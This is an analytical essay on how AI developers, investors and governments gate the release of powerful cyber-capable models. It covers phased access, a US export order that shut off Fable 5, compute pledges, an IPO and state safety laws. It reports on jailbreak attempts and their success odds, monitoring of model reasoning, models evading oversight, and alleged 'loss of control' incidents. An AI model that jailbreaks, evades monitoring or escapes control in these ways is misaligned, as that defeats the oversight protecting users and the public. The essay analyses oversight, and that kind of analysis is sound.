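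Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It gave a version without cyber guardrails to its own teams and vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google said it could release such abilities safely only in phases. On 13 October it released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers and said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

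| Model | Who decided on access | What wider access depended on | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic, which named no person or committee in its announcement | "Highly robust safeguards" | Fable for everyone; Mythos for vetted applicants |
| GPT-6 Astra | The chief executive or his designee, under OpenAI's framework | Tests and adjustment of the safeguards | A broad release that refuses advanced hacking requests |
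| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, under Google's usual procedure | Stronger safeguards and feedback from early testers | A general paid release after 13 days |

Google is the clearest about who decides. Google (2026) writes in its annual report on responsible AI that the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", which makes the forum an approval gate. This describes the general procedure, so it doesn't show whether anyone on the forum wanted Argon's first phase to last longer.

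All three companies left themselves a lot of freedom to decide when to widen access. Anthropic said it would not make Mythos widely available until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. "Robust" is a much looser standard than a numerical threshold set in advance.

The length of the first phase matters because defenders need time to repair the flaws they find. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they would fix about 26% in the 13 days between Argon's announcement and its general release, and about 77% in the roughly nine weeks between the Mythos preview and Fable 5. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google because it had opened Fairwind with other Gemini models at the start of September. Defenders also keep part of their advantage after a general release, as long as the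 public version's safeguards hold.

Google had commercial reasons to keep Argon's first phase short. CNA reported that the company had dropped its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro in September and was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Nobody has shown that this pressure shortened the phase, but it would have made it more awkward for reviewers to ask for another month.

### Sorting users and watching them

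According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company first checks the applicant organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner may use the model for tasks such as simulating attacks and analysing malicious software, but only for defence or academic research. It can give access only to its own security teams, must track which employees use the model, and can't share or resell access.

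A background check on a bank can't establish that all its security engineers are honest. The record of who used the model therefore matters as much as the check, because it lets the bank or Google trace misuse to a person and remove that person's access. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Mythos data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, except for some that already had an agreement that it would store nothing.

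Developers can also set different limits for different users of the same model. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and has extended its monitoring of those users across conversations. Looking at one conversation isn't enough because a user can keep trying in others. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10).

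Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards may block an answer that the model would have given. But the figure shows how important it is to notice a persistent user before the tenth try. A single refusal rate is limited evidence for a release, because the danger depends on how many attempts OpenAI allows.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. A company can relax such limits gradually as it learns which alarms are false, but tightening them would be much harder after customers had built their work around a more permissive model.

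### Fable 5 is switched off

Withdrawal is the most drastic control, and Anthropic had to use it within days of releasing Fable 5. The company received a US government export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. Export controls restrict who may receive or use a technology, and this order required Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

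CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic therefore disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

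The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the concern. The Hacker News linked the controls to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. If that was the reason, officials doubted the safeguards that were supposed to make Fable safer to release than Mythos.

Anthropic negotiated with the government and agreed to work with it on standards for assessing the security of AI models. With the government's approval, it first restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, a new restriction meant that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead of Fable 5 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

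The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model very quickly, but can cut off a particular group only if it can identify who belongs to it. If Anthropic had known each user's nationality, it could have kept Fable running for Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for AI companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises them to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. That would mean collecting sensitive information from millions of people in case a government asks for it, so some companies may reasonably prefer the risk of another shutdown.

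### What a company can't take back

Anthropic could obey the order because Fable ran on servers it could control. It could not have done so if it had published the model's weights. Google publishes the weights of a less powerful family of models called Gemma. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants by the time Gemma 4 launched. Google can stop offering new downloads, but it can't delete the copies developers already have.

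An invented example shows how much publishing a model's weights, instead of hosting it, changes the review. Suppose a faulty model does 5 units of harm each week, and its developer takes four weeks to notice. If the developer hosts the model, it can then switch the model off, and the total harm is 20. If it has published the weights, the harm might continue for two years, until better defences make the model harmless, and reach 520. Suppose also that delaying the release to find and repair the fault does 10 units of harm. The developer should then delay a hosted release only if the chance of a fault is above 50% (10 ÷ 20), but should delay publishing the weights if the chance is above about 2% (10 ÷ 520).

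A hosted release can therefore be part of the review. The developer can start with 50 organisations, learn from how they use the model, and stop if something goes wrong. Reviewers have to finish their work before the developer publishes weights, because it can't recall the copies afterwards. They also have to assess the model without its safeguards, since people who hold the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

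Anthropic made Opus 5.5 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Yet in Anthropic's own results, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on a test of hacking ability, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can still offer Opus 5.5 to the public because it controls the model's safeguards. It would lose that control if it published the weights, so publishing them would be a very different decision from offering the model online.

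Some harms from a hosted model can't be reversed. If a criminal has used the model to write an attack program, switching the model off won't delete the program. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't withdraw that copy. A review after release can limit further damage, but reviewers still need to look beforehand for severe harms that could happen in the first few days.

In 2021, DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, gave everyone access to the three-dimensional protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system. The predictions could help scientists understand diseases and design medicines, but knowledge of proteins can also help someone make a toxin. DeepMind consulted an internal review committee and outside experts before the release. The decision was irreversible because anyone could then copy the structures, so advice given a month later could have changed little.

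The argument for opening AlphaFold was stronger than it would be for Mythos. A malicious user would still need a laboratory and a lot of skill to turn a predicted structure into a weapon, while an exploit for a browser flaw may work within hours. AlphaFold's benefits also depended more on open access, because no list of 50 partners would have included every biologist with a use for one obscure protein.

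AlphaFold shows that a safety review can support a wide release. It is weaker evidence of the reviewers' power, because DeepMind released the protein structures, and we don't know what it would have done if its committee had wanted to withhold them.

### Who benefits from restricted access

Restricted access tends to favour big customers. Anthropic's first partners included several of the world's largest technology companies, some of which, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, are also investors in Anthropic. These partners could search their software for flaws months before a small competitor could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, which often look after widely used software.

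Starting with such companies makes sense because a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects a huge number of people who never use Mythos. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Defenders with access can also help organisations that have none. The security firm Wiz used Argon in a free scanning programme and found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, according to Google, which did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

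Google's application process is harder to defend. Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those that aren't yet customers to instructions for getting started with Google Cloud. A hospital that uses another company's cloud may need protection just as badly. If people outside sales chose which defenders get access, using published criteria, it would be easier to believe that those with the greatest need come first.

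The developer can also gain from calling its own model dangerous, because a model described as too powerful for the public sounds worth buying. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Most of the evidence for Astra's abilities comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which the model built a complete attack on a hardened browser.

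But the restrictions also cost the companies money, which suggests they are not purely marketing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release and accepted safeguards that annoy paying users. Anthropic has cut the price of Mythos by about two thirds since the preview, from $25 to $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a customer sends and from $125 to $40 per million that the model writes. A company trying to profit from scarcity would be unlikely to do that, although the model may also have become cheaper to run. The companies probably believe their warnings and have also noticed that the warnings help sales. Outside tests of the models would help buyers and regulators judge how much of the danger is real.

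Limits on customer access don't restrict the developer's own use of a model. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Argon agents had changed how memory was used across Google's data centres, where a mistake could have affected far more people than a mistake by one Fairwind partner. Google says it monitors the model's reasoning and actions, stops it when necessary, and uses sealed environments for high-risk training and tests.

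The US order against Fable 5 restricted some of Anthropic's own staff, but by nationality, which is a poor guide to who needs a powerful hacking tool or can be trusted with one. Google's conditions for Fairwind partners would be a better starting point for rules on developers' own employees. A partner bank, for example, has to limit the unguarded model to its security teams and record who uses it, and Google can reasonably do the same with its own staff.

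## Safety conditions on money: acquisitions, computing budgets and share offerings

Google can set conditions for its Fairwind partners because it owns Gemini 4 Argon and can cut them off. In 2014 the founders of DeepMind, then an independent London company, tried to set safety conditions on Google before selling it the company. Seven years later they gave up seeking more legal independence. A review could stop a project most cheaply before a company commits its money, but the best-known promises about money and safety have a poor record, mainly because the company that made the promise still controlled the money. Stanford University has done better on a small scale by withholding research grants until applicants finish a review.

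### DeepMind's agreement with Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Most of what the public knows about the safety terms comes from Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine investigation published about five years after the sale. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), whenever DeepMind might create it. Another source said that all three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board.

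DeepMind was in a good position to ask for such terms because Hassabis could have refused to sell. The company had plenty of cash, and he had outlined a plan to fund research by designing games. After the sale, he had much less bargaining power. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed to other companies in Google's group covered only about a quarter of its staff costs.

Outsiders couldn't tell whether the Ethics Board did anything. The Guardian reported in 2017 that the public had learned of the board only through a leak, and that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. This secrecy doesn't prove that the board was idle. A board that controls only a future technology has little to do until the technology exists, but if its members never meet, they may not notice when the technology arrives.

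The founders also wanted more independence for the whole company. They considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks with Google were over, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Most of its members would be senior Google executives, although the 2014 agreement was supposed to stop Google from taking control of the technology on its own.

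### What would have made the agreement enforceable

The agreement was useful only if somebody was willing and able to enforce it, and after the sale Google owned the company on the other side. A subsidiary can in principle sue its parent, but the parent normally chooses the directors who would have to decide to sue. The founders also had personal reasons to avoid a fight. They could not yet leave with all their money from the sale, and a source told Hodson that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had pushed back the date when they could by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million.

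DeepMind's health business supplied an app called Streams to British hospitals. In 2016, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman promised that patient data would never be linked to Google's products. In November 2018, after giving the hospitals three days' notice, DeepMind announced that Google would absorb the business.

DeepMind had set up an Independent Review Panel for its health work. One member, Mike Bracken, had already quit because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people familiar with the event. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought it provided more radical governance than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly. But the hospitals had a power the panel lacked,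 since DeepMind told Hodson that their contracts would move to Google only with their consent, so each hospital could refuse the move for its own patients.

A similar arrangement for AGI would have needed an organisation outside Google with its own rights. For instance, a trust could have owned the technology and licensed it to Google, with the licence ending if Google broke the terms. The trust would also have needed its own money, trustees whom Google couldn't replace, and the right to inspect DeepMind's work.

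The agreement also needed a clear test of when its main condition applied. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and a company that would lose control of its technology by announcing AGI has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't achieved it yet. A cruder trigger, such as a set of test results or an amount of computing power, would have been harder to dispute.

Google might have refused to buy DeepMind on terms like these, or offered much less. Stronger terms also might not have made the technology safer. The known members of the Ethics Board had founded DeepMind and wanted to build AGI, so they were independent of Google but not of the project they were supposed to oversee. They might have approved something a board of outsiders would have stopped.

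Hassabis also drew influence from his staff's loyalty. Google needed DeepMind's researchers, and many of them cared more about his mission than about Google. This gave him some power that didn't rely on a court or a contract, but it depended on his position. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind in AI, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026). He also became Alphabet's chief scientist, so he may still have a lot of influence, but his successor won't automatically inherit it.

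### A fifth of which computing power?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team over the next four years. The team would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, said when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

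An invented example shows how much leeway such a promise gives a company. A company has secured 1,000 units of computing power, to be delivered evenly over four years, and promises 20% of it to safety research, which is 200 units, or 50 a year. The company then buys much more computing power, as a fast-growing AI developer would.

| Year | Computing power available | Safety research gets | Share |
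|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |

The company has kept its promise, but by the fourth year safety research gets only a fortieth of the total. Many people who heard "20%" would have expected a fifth of everything, or 750 units. A pledge therefore needs to specify what the percentage is a share of.

The pledge also needs dates. The company could give its safety team nothing for three years and all 200 units in the fourth, and still meet the pledge. By then it would have trained several models without the research that the pledge was meant to support. Yearly or quarterly minimums would prevent this.

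Finally, someone has to check the safety share, because a company can raise it without running any new experiments by counting work it was doing anyway, such as training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. A checker would need a definition of safety research, records of which teams used the chips, and a list of the requests for chips that the company refused. The finance department could do this and report to a committee of directors each quarter. At OpenAI, the public found out about the shortfall ten months after the promise, from people who talked to a journalist.

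In September 2026 OpenAI's research chief described a 5% to 10% shift to safety work. This could be a bigger effort than the 2023 pledge, although it sounds smaller. In the example, 5% of fourth-year computing power is 100 units, twice what the 2023 pledge provides. If the percentage refers to researchers' time, the two figures can't be compared.

Promises about people are somewhat easier to check. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety work involves roughly 2% of its staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus. Anyone with access to the staff list could count the people who moved. But the promise would still need a date before which they can't all go back to their old jobs.

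Safety researchers may not have enough good experiments to use a fixed share of a company's chips, such as a fifth, and a team that must use up its allowance will run some bad ones. A right to priority could work better. The safety team would ask for chips when it needed them, and a named executive would have to give written reasons for any refusal. That wouldn't guarantee the team a particular amount, but it would let the directors see how often the company put something else first.

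### Grants that wait for a review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began with a rejected grant application. The philosopher Debra Satz mentioned in an email to her co-applicants that universities' existing ethics boards consider risks to a study's participants but not to society. Much AI research has no human participants, so these boards often decline to review it. Satz's remark gave Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who received the email, the idea of linking an ethical review to grant funding, as he recalls in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*.

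Under the new review, applicants for grants from a large AI institute at Stanford add a short statement to their proposal (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). They name the project's main risks to society, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how the research design follows those principles. For example, a team building software to help students stay in education might realise that the software could learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could respond by recruiting a colleague who studies marginalised students and testing how well the software works for different groups.

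The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends those it wants to fund to the review panel, whose members come from fields as different as medicine, history and computer science. The panel can point out new risks, suggest collaborators or ask for changes, and there may be several rounds of discussion with the researchers. The institute releases no money until the researchers have completed the process.

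This is an embedded review, but it is less clear whether it is also an approval gate. Researchers have to finish the review, but the panel only recommends whether to fund them. The institute makes the final decision and could, in theory, fund a project that the panel opposed.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small "seed" grants. It asked for at least one more round of discussion on every large proposal and 29% of the seed proposals, or about 16 of the 41. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, possible misuse, and whether the data represented everyone they should. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all the respondents were willing to go through it again.

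These results are encouraging, especially since many researchers dislike extra paperwork. Bernstein and colleagues also had people from outside the panel and the funding programme conduct the interviews, which should have made it easier for researchers to complain. But researchers may still hold back criticism of a process that controls their grants, and changing a project's design does not always make it safer. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review.

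The journal version, *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), presents the review as a model for other fields with similar risks. Stanford has kept it. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues) draws on five years of running the review to urge the US National Science Foundation to build ethical reflection into its own grants. Stanford HAI, which awards the funding, said that the process had changed since 2020, partly because of administrative problems. The review has lasted longer than either Google's council or Axon's first ethics board, although it is also easier to keep because it burdens its institution so little.

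Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could find a similar point of control in other scarce resources, such as permission to hire. Computing power would suit AI developers better, since nobody can train a large model without it. OpenAI's rule that many research jobs must link to an approved safety case works a little like this, but it applies only after OpenAI has paid for the chips or signed a contract for them, whereas the Stanford panel sees a proposal before anyone has spent the grant.

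The university's example can't show that this would work with billions of dollars. University grants are far smaller than a developer's investments, and a professor whose grant arrives a month late has usually lost only a month. She also can't easily get the money from a less demanding institution, whereas a popular AI company can often find a less demanding investor, which makes it much harder for any single investor to insist on a review.

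### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that this gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions, so the company could still easily change its mind. It has much less freedom with its computing contracts, which commit it to around $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under deals it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on the draft that thezvi quotes. Reuters put the total for cloud, computing and infrastructure higher, at about $518 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, and thezvi estimates roughly $800 billion.

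The *Journal*'s report and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* give details of the largest deals.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111 billion | Payable "regardless of actual usage" |
| Amazon | $110 billion | The same, from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | The same |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Rental of Nvidia chips, until 2033 and 2034 |
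| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity |

Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $67 billion a year. That would roughly cover an average year's bill, but the company also has to pay its staff and other expenses. It signed these contracts because it expected to keep growing fast.

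According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements, because customers mostly pay for what they use while many of the company's costs are fixed.

Fixed computing costs also make a safety delay more expensive. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $3 billion a month and use $2 billion of computing power. If the company pays only for the computing power it uses, a month's delay costs it $1 billion in profit. If it has to pay for the computing power anyway and has no other use for it, the delay costs the full $3 billion. If a serious fault could cost the company $100 billion, then under the formula for GPT-4o's launch date it would wait when the chance of a fault was above 1% in the first case, but only when it was above 3%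 in the second.

The company can recover some of that by using the chips for something else. If it earns $1.5 billion by serving customers with an older model, the net cost of the delay falls to $1.5 billion and the threshold falls to 1.5%. A developer with plenty of other work for its chips can therefore afford to be more careful than one that bought them for a single model.

A right to cancel would help too, but suppliers charge for it. Suppose a company can rent chips for $100 million on fixed terms, or for $115 million with the right to cancel before they arrive. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that a safety review will stop the project, the right to cancel saves it about $10 million on average. That is less than the extra $15 million, so it will probably choose the fixed terms. At a 20% chance, the average saving is about $20 million, and it would choose the right to cancel. A company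 that doesn't expect its reviewers to stop projects will sign contracts that make stopping expensive, and those contracts make the reviewers less likely to stop one.

Some deals have been more flexible. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic's earlier agreement with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 was cancellable. Anthropic has since expanded its business with SpaceX to the much larger sum in the table.

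OpenAI has made even bigger plans. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said it expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. Altman's total comes from a public statement, not a list of contracts, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would still owe if it slowed down. But a company planning on this scale needs a long run of successful new models, and each delayed release postpones some of the revenue from them.

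### Eleven days after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU. The company announced the six-week training delay on 30 November, so spending commitments and new shareholders evidently had not made caution impossible.

Anthropic could afford the delay. If its computing bills were spread evenly and it had wasted every chip for six weeks, it would have lost between $5 billion and $7.5 billion. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering. It wasted far less computing than that, since customers were still using Claude and staff had other work for the chips. The larger cost is probably the delayed revenue from the next model, for which Anthropic hasn't published an estimate.

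Raising money can make it both harder and easier for a company to delay a launch. Investors who put in $81 billion expect growth, but a company with that much cash can miss a few months of growth without running out of money. A smaller rival with the same fixed costs and little cash might have to launch.

Public shareholders also have limited power to object, though they can still sell. The founders vote together through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi explains, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Shares in AI companies were falling generally at the time, so the drop is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. When the share price falls, the company keeps the money it has already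 raised, but its next round becomes more expensive and employees' shares lose value, including those of the people who review models.

The prospectus gives reasons to expect more pressure later. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The 14-day wait before a new model can be used for research restricts that work. Thezvi also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond inviting in outside evaluators. The six-week delay is a small exception, but it would be stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down if the company had been short of cash or a rival had been about to overtake it.

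### What investors check

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One risk is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls this a governance issue and "not an ordinary technology risk" in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In his view, the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that its models' abilities could outpace safety.

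Disclosing risks is different from reviewing them, however. A company lists risks partly so that investors can't later claim it hid them, and describing a risk doesn't oblige the company to reduce it. An investor who reads all 93 pages can decide not to buy shares, but has no say in whether Anthropic trains its next model.

There is very little public evidence that anyone reviews safety as part of an investment decision. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic on five weighted dimensions before its share offering. None was called safety, and the closest was governance, on which Anthropic scored 8.0. PitchBook said this score could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5, depending on what the prospectus showed about who controlled the company and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its status. An analyst may care about those questions because they affect the share price, without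 considering whether the trustees could stop a dangerous training run. Investors may ask tougher questions in private, and large ones such as Google and Amazon have engineers who could understand the answers.

Evidence from the developers is just as limited. The listed duties of OpenAI's advisory group do not include reviewing investment decisions. The company's directors would probably treat a chip contract as ordinary business, so their duty to consider only the mission would not apply.

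An investor could copy Stanford and pay in stages. It might promise a developer $10 billion, pay $2 billion at once, and release the rest after an outside assessor approved the safety case for the next training run. The assessor would need a clear standard, and the investor would have to be willing to withhold the other $8 billion even when rival investors offered money without conditions. In a year when one company could raise $81 billion in a single offering, few developers would have to accept such terms.

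Suppliers of computing power may have more leverage, because there are fewer of them. A cloud company could write a safety condition into a contract, much as Google does when it lets security teams use Argon. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. A supplier that could withhold chips on safety grounds could also use that power to delay a rival's launch, so someone independent of both companies would have to decide whether the developer had met the condition.

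## Checks from outside: legal duties and evaluators inside the companies

A government doesn't compete with AI developers or sell them chips, so it could judge more fairly than a supplier whether a developer has met a safety condition. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have rules for companies that build the most capable models. Most of these rules require a company to write down how it decides, but leave the decision to the company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside researchers work inside the companies, where they could see more than a regulator normally does. OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, on much narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

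### The European code: a gate that the company operates

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The code's safety chapter comes close to requiring an approval gate. A company must define in advance its criteria for acceptable risk and then assess each model against them. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. Because the condition covers development and use as well as sale, it also applies to scaling decisions and internal deployment.

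But the company writes the criteria and judges whether it has met them. The EU's AI Office can challenge that judgement. However, the main document it receives, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, is due only when the company puts the model on the market, after most of the training is over. The code also requires tests by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone suitable.

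The code assigns responsibility inside the company more specifically than the American laws do. The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, have to manage it. Someone who doesn't run that work, such as a chief risk officer, has to monitor how well they manage it. A board committee or similar body oversees both, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement. This separation of roles would help with the problem at Microsoft, where one of the executives overseeing responsible AI was also, by a colleague's account, pressing for speed.

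Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Because the limit depends on the previous year's revenue, it is low for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. By the third quarter of 2026 the company was taking in more than that every day. The Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market is therefore a much bigger threat than the fine.

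### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

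SB 53 covers internal deployment. A company's framework must describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use every three months, unless it proposes another reasonable schedule. The law does not require an equivalent review before training begins.

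A company subject to SB 53 has an approval gate only if it writes one into its framework. Suppose one developer promises never to launch a model without its safety chief's signature, and another promises only to consider the safety chief's views. If both launch a model over the safety chief's objection, only the first has broken the law, and it can be fined up to $1 million. A lawyer trying to limit the company's legal risk will therefore recommend the second promise. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate framework for legal purposes, which critics suspect is the less demanding one.

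The fine is also small compared with the cost of waiting. In the invented example of a company that loses $1 billion in profit from a month's delay, a $1 million fine is a thousandth of the lost profit. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may do more. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, and the company may not retaliate, but the protection doesn't give them the power to refuse a launch.

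In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and closely follows California's law, including its coverage of internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

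Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported all three. He argues that it made sense to start with disclosure because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Disclosure, in his view, would produce the evidence for better laws later.

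The attack on Hugging Face showed a limit of disclosure laws, because SB 53 gave California no power to stop OpenAI's tests. The state sued in November, four months after the damage. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Even if he proves all 80, a court can only address past incidents and set conditions for the future.

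### A voluntary accord and a power to block

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord calls for an audit that SB 53 does not require, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have had some influence, since OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its outside assessors.

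In his essay, Amodei says he wants a law that would let the government block the deployment of an AI model if tests revealed unacceptable risks. He compares AI with aircraft, which need technical testing before they may carry passengers. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

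This would be a real approval gate outside the company. Its weakness is that the test comes after the developer has paid to train the model. Later in 2026 Amodei called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. A power to block training would also prevent risky use inside the company, because the model would never be built. It would be harder to apply, though, because the government would have to predict what a model will be able to do before it is built.

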